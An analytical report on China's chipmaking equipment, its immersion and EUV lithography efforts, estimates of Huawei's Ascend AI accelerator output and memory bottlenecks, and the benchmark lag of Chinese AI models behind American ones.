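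Beijing now uses plant approvals to raise the share of Chinese equipment. Reuters reported that a chipmaker seeking approval to build or expand a plant must show, through its purchase tenders, that at least half the equipment will be Chinese. The government has not published this rule, and the report relies on three unnamed sources. One said the authorities prefer much more than 50% and eventually want 100%. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the authorities usually reject applications below the threshold but sometimes make exceptions for the most advanced lines, where no suitable Chinese machines exist.

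Lithography takes nearly a quarter of equipment spending, and almost all of that money goes to foreign suppliers. If officials count by value, a typical fab would therefore have to buy about two-thirds of its other equipment (50 / 75) from Chinese firms to meet the requirement.

YMTC wants to buy up to 70% of the machines for its fourth flash-memory factory from Chinese suppliers, well above the share in its existing plants, according to *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026). Flash memory suits this plan because its makers add capacity mainly by stacking more layers, which relies more on etching and deposition than on fine lithography. But the most advanced flash memory still depends on foreign machines, according to *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026).

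SMIC and CXMT both lost a significant share of their chips because of Chinese equipment, Nikkei reported. If a fab's yield drops from 80% to 70%, it has to process 14% more wafers for the same output, so chipmakers elsewhere rarely risk using an unproven supplier. An executive at a Chinese toolmaker told Nikkei that Chinese fabs "have no choice" but to keep giving local machines a chance.

Uneven quality may be part of the problem. In November 2026 China released its first quality-management standard for chipmaking equipment and components, and Naura led the work on it, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Chipmaking Equipment Quality Standard to Boost Industry Competitiveness*. Until then the industry had relied on general manufacturing standards.

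### The Chinese immersion scanner

On 27 July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners, and ASML's shares fell 8%. Reuters then named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, in a story The Straits Times ran under the headline *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of capital. It has no website and has published nothing about its work.

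Earlier accounts named other firms. In 2025 Nikkei reported that Huawei, the toolmaker SiCarrier and the start-up Yuliangsheng were developing China's first immersion scanner together. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the country's best-known lithography company, had been promising one for years. These efforts are probably parts of a single programme. Reuters' source said that Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and company records show that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address.

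The Information expected about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. *China's DUV shock* (Li, 2026) describes this as limited production, which is more accurate than Reuters's description of it as mass production. By comparison, ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025. Gilli and colleagues think that five machines, spread over several chipmakers, are still at the development stage. At 20 a year, China would need about 17 years to build as many immersion scanners as the 343 its chipmakers had imported by early 2026.

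Reuters' source said that the machine needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's. A fab needs more than a scanner that can print the right pattern on a wafer. JP Morgan's analysts also listed good yield, accurate overlay, high throughput and reliability "over thousands of wafer runs". A fab also has to retest much of its process when it adopts a new scanner, and it will not do that for a machine that often breaks down.

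SMEE's history shows how long this stage can last. An executive told Nikkei that one customer's SMEE machine still didn't work properly after a year in the fab. The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США* quotes an anonymous industry expert who says SMEE has spent about a decade promising a scanner for 28 nm chips "in half a year", while the best machine it has produced in series is for 90 nm.

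If Aishengna's scanner exposes 150 wafers an hour and is available 70% of the time, it would average 105 wafers an hour. An ASML machine that exposes 275 and is available 97% of the time would average about 267. At those rates, the 25 Chinese scanners planned by the end of 2027 would expose as many wafers as about ten ASML machines. The Chinese rates are guesses, but a machine this slow could still be useful. A fab could print coarse layers on it and keep its ASML scanners for the critical ones. The fab could also fall back on it if ASML stopped deliveries or repairs.

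Photoresist is a separate obstacle. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for immersion resist, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). A fab with a Chinese scanner would therefore still depend on Japanese resist.

Forecasts of when China will have a scanner that could replace ASML's differ by years. @lithos_graphein rejects estimates that China will be able to make the banned immersion models by 2030 as too early. James expects the first viable Chinese scanner capable of 7 nm in 2038. The 2015 roadmap set a target of domestic immersion scanners before 2025, which China missed by at least a year and a half even if the 2026 machines count.

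### The EUV prototype and the 15-watt light source

Reuters reported in December 2025 that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine (*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, carried by Daily Sabah, 2025). The team, which includes former ASML engineers, finished it in early 2025, according to a summary by Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it. The engineers used parts from older ASML machines, bought second-hand, and the wider project also salvages parts from used Nikon and Canon scanners.

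The government aims to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Neither date refers to volume production. ASML shipped its first sample EUV machines in 2006, and TSMC and Samsung did not use EUV to make their most advanced chips until 2019. If China also needed 13 years after its prototype, it would reach that point in about 2038.

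China could be faster because it knows that the method works. 최's *중국 다음 굴기는 EUV...'中 맨해튼 프로젝트' 재조명* reports that Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at SemiAnalysis, has said only the timing is in doubt. The project recruited Lin Nan, who had led light-source technology at ASML, and his team applied for eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. The optics seem further behind. The Changchun Institute of Optics, which leads this work, has connected an EUV source to a working optical system, but its mirrors are several steps behind Zeiss's in accuracy and consistency.

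Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2024 by former members of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, exhibited a prototype EUV light source at a trade fair in autumn 2026 but did not switch it on. It claims more than 15 watts of EUV power, over 100 hours of continuous running and 90% domestic components. Outsiders cannot verify these figures, and Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that the 90% could refer to the number of parts or to their value.

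The 15 watts are probably not comparable with ASML's figures. ASML measures power at the intermediate focus, the point where the collector mirror delivers the light to the rest of the scanner. Tom's Hardware presumes that Langdao measured at the plasma, before the collector had lost any light. Langdao's specifications support this. It claims to turn a little over 2% of its laser's 1,000 watts into EUV light, which gives about 20 watts at the plasma. For 15 watts to reach the intermediate focus, the collector would have to deliver three-quarters of that light, but even the best EUV mirrors reflect only about 70%.

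If a quarter of the light got through the collector, the source would deliver about 4 watts. ASML's current sources deliver about 600 watts, and its machines expose more than 220 wafers an hour. With optics as good as ASML's, a source that actually delivered 15 watts could expose roughly ten wafers an hour, and one that delivered 4 watts could expose two or three.

Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that Langdao's source is three to five years from mass production and that the main hurdles are power and long-term stability. Cymer, ASML's light-source company, took about six years to raise its source's power from 11 watts to between 125 and 150. Engineers can still use a weak source to test photoresists, mirrors and mask inspection.

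Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV scanner within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul suspects that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade Western governments that their controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects have to show results and attract new money.

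China may also develop a different light source instead of copying ASML's. A Tsinghua project aims to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator, in which tightly bunched electrons radiate together. Gilli and colleagues consider switching to a new technology like this China's most rational bet because ASML would not have a long lead in it, but they say that none of the alternatives is close to replacing today's machines.

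### Did denial create the market for Chinese tools?

Before the controls, Chinese toolmakers struggled to sell to Chinese fabs. A former Naura employee told Reuters that fabs such as SMIC preferred American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until the American restrictions left them no choice. CSIS's commentary mainly argues that the controls got fabs to buy Chinese tools by giving them and the toolmakers a shared interest, after decades of government pressure had disappointing results.

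In an earlier CSIS study, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue that unilateral American controls led Chinese fabs to "design out" American machines in favour of Chinese, Japanese or European ones. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers that lose sales under the controls, funded the study. ASML has the same interest, and its finance chief makes a similar argument against the MATCH Act. The company's annual report warns of competitors that geopolitics has pushed towards self-sufficiency.

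Allen, also writing for CSIS, replies that Beijing had decided on this course long before. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and the 2015 roadmap set targets for Chinese machines up to EUV, with EUV due before 2030. AMEC received state investment in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the main American controls. Allen doubts that any change in American policy would persuade Beijing to stop.

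He also points to solar cells. The United States never restricted the equipment for making them, yet Chinese firms now dominate both the cells and the equipment. Naura makes machines for producing both solar cells and chips. Allen says China has done better in solar equipment because it is much simpler than chipmaking equipment, though the two are similar.

Allen's history is convincing on what Beijing wanted but less so on what the fabs would have bought, because Chinese tools still had only 10% to 15% of the market after several years of targets and subsidies. The solar case shows that a country can replace foreign machines without being denied them, but denial may still matter when the Chinese machine is clearly worse. Solar manufacturers could switch with little loss, whereas SMIC had a strong reason to stay with Applied Materials as long as it could.

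Denial seems to have sped up purchases of Chinese machines more than the invention of new ones. Chinese firms have gained most in cleaning, furnaces and older types of etching, where their machines were already nearly adequate. In EUV, which the Netherlands has withheld since 2019, China has a prototype. Some of the gains come from the 50% rule, which makes fabs choose Chinese suppliers even where foreign machines remain on sale. Beijing might have introduced that rule anyway, but fear of being cut off probably made fabs more willing to accept it.

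Controls on parts and expertise have the opposite effect. Until October 2022, Chinese toolmakers could generally buy American components and hire American consultants, and since then they have had to do without both.

### The argument for continuing to sell scanners

@lithos_graphein, who claims 30 years in lithography, accepts that denying China equipment can speed up substitution, and thinks the best way to stop China from building good scanners is to keep selling it some of ASML's. The engineer argues that if even Nikon cannot get its scanners into advanced fabs, a Chinese newcomer has no chance while ASML's are available. A toolmaker needs a demanding customer to improve its machine, and continued sales would deprive Aishengna of one.

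Ending ASML's service would have the opposite effect, because the engineer expects Aishengna to take over the maintenance. The engineer values the roughly 350 scanners at over $25 billion, or about $71 million each, which is a plausible price. The engineer thinks the data they generate is worth even more, because ASML uses it to improve its designs.

The first half of the argument fits the past better than the present. SMEE failed to win over Chinese fabs while ASML was selling freely, but Aishengna started production after two years in which China imported about 179 immersion scanners. Because the Chinese government can refuse permission for new plants, it can also force fabs to try Chinese scanners. Continued sales of foreign scanners would probably limit how much fabs relied on the Chinese ones, but would not keep them out.

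The value of the data is harder to judge from outside ASML, but a service company that tracked hundreds of scanners for years would learn far more than a laboratory that dismantled one. The engineer was warning about the Senate version of the MATCH Act, which would cut off ASML's servicing in China. The warning would be weaker if, as Eastland reports, the final version only requires American permission for servicing.

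### What company data can show

Allen collected research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. It grew explosively after 2015 and kept rising fast after 2021, though at a somewhat lower rate. This does not fit the simple account that the controls set off a boom. Allen suggests that growth may have slowed because the controls of 2022 and 2023 cut Chinese firms off from foreign help, or because fabs spent their money on stockpiling foreign machines instead. He says the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

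The sample leaves out SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which do not publish such figures. Huawei's spending on tools probably grew most after the United States blacklisted it, so the missing firms are the ones most likely to show a boom. Allen's data also end in 2024, before the latest rise in the Chinese market share.

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere, uses a stricter method to study American suppliers. It matches them with their Chinese customers and examines what happened after the US government put a customer under export controls. The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those not under controls. Their shares lost a combined $130 billion beyond what market movements would predict, and their profits, employment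 and bank borrowing also fell. The study found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with others at home or in friendly countries.

The study covers American suppliers in many industries, so it does not show how well Chinese toolmakers did. Its most relevant finding is that suppliers withdrew from more Chinese customers than the rules required. Those additional customers also had to look elsewhere, which would have enlarged the market for Chinese substitutes.

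American toolmakers seem to have fared better than the average supplier in that study. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA each increased their revenue faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, according to Allen's figures, which include an estimate for 2024. Stockpiling probably explains much of this. American toolmakers also told CSIS that their sales in China would have grown much faster if fabs had not been designing out their tools, though they have an interest in saying so. If the Chinese share rose from 25% to 35% by value in 2025, foreign suppliers' share fell from 75% to 65%, which would have reduced their sales by about 13% in a market of constant size.

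The controls also moved some American production abroad. Allen found that the three firms' equipment sales in China were 1.1 times total US exports of such equipment to China in 2016 and 3.1 times by 2024, because the firms were shipping more from other countries. Early controls often applied only to goods shipped from the United States, so a company could avoid them by manufacturing in Singapore or Malaysia. Chinese customers have since begun to demand that foreign toolmakers ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of their supply chains.

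## How many AI chips China can make

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI accelerators in 2026, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Nvidia will make about four times as many, and each of its chips is roughly seven times as fast, so Huawei's chips will have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Only about one in six of Huawei's accelerators will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Other published estimates for 2026 differ several-fold, mostly because they use different values for a few inputs to a short calculation.

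### From wafers to accelerators

good logic dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

accelerators = packaging yield × the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ dies per accelerator) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator)

Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each and eight HBM stacks. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², equal to 106 of these dies, but dies at the round edge are incomplete. Dividing the wafer's circumference (942 mm) by the diagonal of a square die of the same area (36 mm) gives a fair estimate of the number lost, about 26, which leaves about 80 complete dies per wafer.

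In the textbook yield model, the share of dies that work is e^(−A×D), where A is the die area, here 6.65 cm², and D is the average number of defects per cm². At 0.1 defects per cm², 51% of the dies work, which gives 41 good dies per wafer. At 0.25, only 19% work, which gives 15. With two dies per accelerator and Epoch AI's figure of 80% for packaging yield, a wafer is enough for 16 accelerators at the lower defect rate and six at the higher one.

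SMIC keeps its defect rate secret, but the higher rate looks closer to the real one. Epoch AI uses a 70% yield for a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip as an example, which implies 0.26 defects per cm². Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that CNAS put SMIC's 7 nm yield at 26% and TSMC's at 90% in September 2026. He doesn't give the die size, which is needed to work out a defect rate from a yield. If the 26% refers to a die as large as the 910C's, it implies 0.2 defects per cm².

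Huawei cut the two dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, to about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks this was to raise yield, because the 950 depends much more on SMIC. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) argues that joining smaller dies with advanced packaging would let Chinese firms make chips in large volumes at reasonable yields. A wafer holds about 143 of the smaller dies. The table assumes that SMIC gives Ascend chips 20,000 wafers a month, the highest figure in the baseline forecast by Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis.

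| Chip | Defects per cm² | Yield | Good dies a year | Accelerators a year, if memory is plentiful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 910C | 0.1 | 51% | 9.9 million | 3.9 million |
| 910C | 0.25 | 19% | 3.6 million | 1.5 million |
| 950 | 0.1 | 67% | 23.0 million | 9.2 million |
| 950 | 0.25 | 37% | 12.6 million | 5.1 million |

Patel and colleagues write that these wafers would supply millions of Ascend dies a month. They probably mean a year, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million of the larger dies even without defects.

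Limited memory supply lowers all four results. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so that is enough for 250,000 chips before packaging losses. Even at the higher defect rate, SMIC could make enough logic dies for seven times as many chips.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become finished Ascend chips, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. Multi-patterning probably accounts for only two to six weeks of the difference. Wafers SMIC started after April 2026 will therefore become accelerators in 2027, as will most of the output from any capacity it added this year.

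### How many wafers SMIC has

Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these estimates conservative. Tom's Hardware describes a plan to raise 7 nm and 5 nm output fivefold in two years to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a much lower starting point of about 20,000. It also gives 30,000 to 50,000 for all of SMIC's lines at 22 nm and finer in 2025. The 45,000 estimate for 7 nm and below alone is above the low end of that range and close to the high end.

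Huawei is also building fabs. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, which summarised a Financial Times report in 2025, three were under construction and would together surpass SMIC's output on comparable lines. SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. However, the latest account, *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, an Economist article in Hindustan Times, says SMIC's capacity is limited and expanding slowly, largely because it struggles to get high-end tools.

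Ascend chips share these wafers with phone chips. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million devices with its Kirin processors since August 2023, according to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026). With a die size of 137 mm² and the higher defect rate, a wafer gives about 325 good phone chips, so those devices used roughly 8,500 wafers a month. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million accelerators would correspond to about 10,000 wafers a month if SMIC made all the dies.

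Together, the two need less than half the capacity Patel and colleagues estimate, but almost all of a capacity of 20,000. In that case logic would be nearly as scarce as memory, even before Cambricon and other Chinese designers got any wafers. Huawei could free some wafers by making fewer phones, since rivals such as Xiaomi and Oppo buy their processors from TSMC. Patel and colleagues say SMIC preferred phone chips because small dies yield better, but that could change quickly.

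### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei's past output doesn't reliably indicate SMIC's capacity because much of the silicon came from Taiwan. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company.

That stock could have covered everything Huawei shipped in those years. By Patel and colleagues' count, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 two-die 910Cs. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, these shipments required about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million allowing for a 20% loss in packaging. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, so Huawei probably ended 2025 with more logic dies than it had memory for.

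Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. If they were right, Huawei's output in the second half of 2026 and in 2027 will be the first good test of what SMIC can make. They also believe that Huawei still gets network switches and server processors from TSMC through shell companies, which would save SMIC's wafers for accelerators.

### Why the published estimates differ

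The market research firm IDC found that Huawei shipped 572,000 Ascend chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from 300,000 a year earlier, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin*. This is the only figure here that counts chips already shipped. The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering forecast 400,000 units for 2025, one of the lower forecasts.

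| Source | Date | What the figure covers in 2026 | Figure | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 910Cs with Chinese HBM | 250,000 to 300,000 | Expected HBM stacks divided by eight |
| Semiconductor Engineering | 2025 | All Ascends | Over 1 million | Huawei's plans |
| American Enterprise Institute | April 2026 | China's chip capacity against the US-led industry's | 1% to 2% | No calculation given |
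| IAPS | 2026 | AI chips made in China against US companies' output | 1% to 2% | No calculation given |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | All Ascends | 1.5 million, under 4% of Nvidia's compute | Sum over each source of memory |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Ascends with Chinese HBM | 240,000, about 0.5% of Nvidia's compute | HBM wafers, yield and memory per chip |
| Báo Hà Tĩnh, citing IDC | 2026 | Ascends shipped in China, January to June | 572,000 | Market tracking |

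Estimates of how China compares with American firms depend most on the unit. Epoch AI estimates Huawei at 25% of Nvidia by number of chips but under 4% by compute. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. If only accelerators with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) count, Huawei is at about 0.5% of Nvidia by compute and 1.4% by memory bandwidth. IAPS's estimate of 1% to 2% is compatible with Epoch AI's range because it compares China with all American firms, not only Nvidia.

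The estimates also differ in their assumptions about memory. Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. IDC's count for the first half suggests that was too low. Part of the reason is that Huawei planned 750,000 Ascend 950PRs for 2026, which probably use slower Chinese memory instead of HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading language models.

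Timing assumptions can matter as much as the choice of bottleneck. Epoch AI treats SemiAnalysis's forecasts of CXMT's HBM capacity as year-end levels and allows five months from wafer to finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut its 2026 estimate for accelerators with Chinese HBM by three quarters. Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's estimates for these accelerators are similar but not independent, because both start from SemiAnalysis's wafer forecasts.

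The American Enterprise Institute calls logic China's most consequential bottleneck and the hardest to replace, but Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis say memory limits output today. Huawei's prices support the second view. Its 950PR and 950DT use the same logic die but different memory. The price of the 950PR rose about 20% this year, according to Tom's Hardware. In September, Huawei raised the price of the 950DT, which needs HBM, by 60% and blamed tight component supply, according to The Straits Times (*Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*). If logic dies were the main shortage, the two prices should have risen by similar amounts, though the increases came at different times of year.

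The institute's figures also need adjusting because they use a Huawei target for 2026 that is probably out of date. The target of 1.6 million logic dies is enough for at most 800,000 accelerators, while Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million accelerators would require 3 million dies even if no package failed. Dies from TSMC may have filled part of the difference.

Huawei's revenue forecast is a reason for caution about Epoch AI's projection of 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips that year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. If it ships 1.5 million, its revenue per accelerator will fall from about $9,300 to $8,000, even though prices have risen. Huawei may have made the forecast before the price increases, or the cheaper 950PR may pull the average down, but Huawei may also ship fewer chips than Epoch AI expects.

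Market share is weaker evidence of output, because Chinese suppliers can gain share without producing more when foreign supply shrinks, as it has under export rules and Beijing's own restrictions. According to Lupa.cz's *Opačný efekt sankcí, Čína vytvořila vlastní AI čipy a podíl Nvidie klesá*, IDC gives Huawei 28% of the Chinese market and Nvidia 34%. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says Ascend already outsells Nvidia there, by the company's own estimate. Smuggling also gives China chips it did not make. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, which would be about a million accelerators at 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

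### Huawei's roadmap

In September 2026, Huawei announced that the training version of its next chip would arrive three quarters earlier than planned, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

| Chip | Planned release | Announced memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | Up to 144 GB at 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027 | Up to 288 GB at 9.6 TB/s for the 960 series |
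| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | As above |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 384 GB at 38.4 TB/s |

Each generation of Huawei's chips is supposed to have about twice the computing power of the one before, but this will not double the total computing power Huawei can produce while memory is the bottleneck. The 950DT does 10^15 eight-bit operations a second with up to 144 GB of memory, and the 960 series will do twice as many with up to 288 GB. The same supply of HBM would therefore make half as many chips, each twice as fast. Huawei can gain only where computing power grows faster than memory. Four-bit calculation may be such a case, since Lupa.cz reports up to 8 × 10^15 four-bit operations a second for the 960 series, four times the 950's figure.

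Huawei's later chips will need more silicon. SMIC makes the 950 and 960 on its N+3 process, and its next process, N+4, should be only about 20% denser. To get four times the 950's speed, the 970 would need over three times as much logic area at the same clock speed and design efficiency. Most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, so Epoch AI calls Huawei's near-term plan largely a packaging roadmap. Larger packages also make each failure more expensive.

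Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia in chip performance until at least 2030, and the gap on paper to widen from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027. The 17.5 figure may be too high. Somala and Bye (2026) mention in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Epoch AI's summary of its report, that Huawei had shown its accelerated roadmap only a week earlier. If Huawei's 960 series reaches its announced four-bit speed, it will be almost a quarter as fast as Nvidia's Rubin, which runs at 3.5 × 10^16 operations a second. But Huawei has yet to ship the chip, and Nvidia's more mature software usually gets closer to a chip's peak speed.

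Epoch AI projects that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, will make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. It splits the gap into memory supply and compute per gigabyte of memory. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times as large. In 2028 the factors are 11 and 9, so the gap falls to about 100 times. Chinese memory makers would close most of the supply gap, but Nvidia's faster chips would cancel much of the benefit.

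Epoch AI's projection for 2030 is rougher. If China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

For the years after that, Huawei plans to use LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of logic and bonds them copper to copper. This fits more transistors into the same area without printing finer lines. Huawei already uses the method in its Kirin 9050 phone chip and says the chip's transistor density rose by 53.5%. According to Epoch AI, Huawei will not use it in an Ascend AI chip until 2030.

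Stacking is much harder with large dies because both layers have to work. If 70% of 137 mm² phone dies are good, about half of two-layer stacks will be. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would be good, and about 1% of two-layer stacks. Large dies also produce hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about 10 for a phone chip. Nvidia plans to stack logic on a much denser TSMC process in 2028, two years earlier.

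### Large clusters and their power bill

Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's comparable GB200 system links 72 processors. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the CloudMatrix performs about twice as well as the Nvidia system, and Tom's Hardware reports that it draws nearly four times the power, so it uses about twice as much electricity per calculation.

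China probably has enough electricity for that. Heffernan writes that it added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. He estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use no more than a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. This is one commentator's estimate, but even if the true share were three times as high, electricity would limit Huawei less than memory does.

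Huawei planned to ship far larger systems next, a SuperPoD with 8,192 chips in late 2026 and one with 15,488 a year later. The Straits Times reports that Huawei's network will soon allow clusters of 100,000. In Nvidia's 72-processor rack, all the chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips, so it arranges them in levels, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod and eight pods to a SuperPoD. Data sent to a distant chip crosses shared links, where it may have to wait.

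This suits some workloads better than others. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its parts for each token, developers can spread the parts over many chips that exchange very small messages. If the software keeps most of that traffic local, the SuperPoD could perform well. Huawei has not published how much data can cross from one half of the system to the other, which outsiders would need to know to judge its performance.

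A large cluster also takes chips away from other customers. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, including those made with smuggled memory. On paper they would equal about 80,000 H100s, a twentieth of the capacity xAI's Colossus 2 had by November. Xu says Huawei has no plans for large-scale exports because it cannot meet demand at home.

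### What Huawei could make without the controls

The closest estimate is from Patel and colleagues, who calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all of China's leading-edge logic capacity, compared with about 300,000 using Chinese memory. The formula above gives the same result if SMIC averages 52,500 wafers a month, uses all of them for 910Cs and achieves a 25% yield. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C equals about 0.8 H100s, so 5 million would be about 4 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia would then lead in output by about six to one instead of 25 to one.

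Five million chips would be unrealistic even without the HBM ban. Making that many would leave no wafers for phones or for other chip designers. It would also take 40 million HBM stacks in one year, about three times the stockpile China built up before the ban. Nvidia needs about 47 million stacks for its 5.9 million chips, at eight per chip. Because HBM is already scarce everywhere, Huawei would have had to outbid American buyers for it.

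The estimate is much less certain if the equipment controls are removed as well. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia will use for Rubin, fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's N+3. If EUV scanners had allowed SMIC to match that density and double its yield to 50%, the same wafers could have provided four times as much compute, or about 16 million H100-equivalents, around 70% of Nvidia's output. But owning the same machines as TSMC would not have guaranteed SMIC the same results, and CXMT or its foreign rivals would have had to supply far more memory.

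Chinese production might also have been smaller without any controls. The research firm Bernstein estimates that Nvidia had 66% of the Chinese market in 2024, and many customers would have kept buying its chips. TSMC would probably have made Huawei's best processors. China could then have had far more AI compute than it has now while making fewer of the chips itself.

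## What the chip shortage has done to Chinese AI models

The best Chinese AI models of late 2026 can do roughly what the best American ones could do six to eight months earlier, a shorter lag than the gap in computing power would suggest. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at about 16 times China's. The compute used in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a country with a sixteenth of the compute would be 21 months behind if compute were the only factor (log 16 / log 5 = 1.7 years). Pilz and colleagues found a smaller gap in March 2025, with 75% of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China, though their data covered only 10% to 20% of world capacity. By the same calculation, that five-to-one ratio would still mean a lag of a year.

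Either compute matters less than supporters of denial believe, or Chinese developers are making up for the shortage in other ways.

### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind, it takes the best open-weight model on a given day and counts the months since the last date when no model was clearly better. It then averages this over every day in a period. In autumn 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The average from January to May 2026 was four months.

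Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag is probably too short, because Epoch counts an open-weight model as level with an older one if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated versions of the data. If the open model's main score had to be higher, the lag would be six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out five months earlier and scored 153.5, so on a direct comparison Kimi was at least five months behind. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

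The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. The tests DeepSeek reported suggested a lag of two months. CAISI's estimate is longer because it also uses private tests. V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but only 44% on a private programming test where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

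CAISI rates the ability of models and the difficulty of tasks on a single scale, and the difference between the two determines a model's chance of solving a task. Each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times better. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, V4 Pro would solve it about 24% of the time. A lag of eight months can therefore mean a large difference in usefulness on hard tasks.

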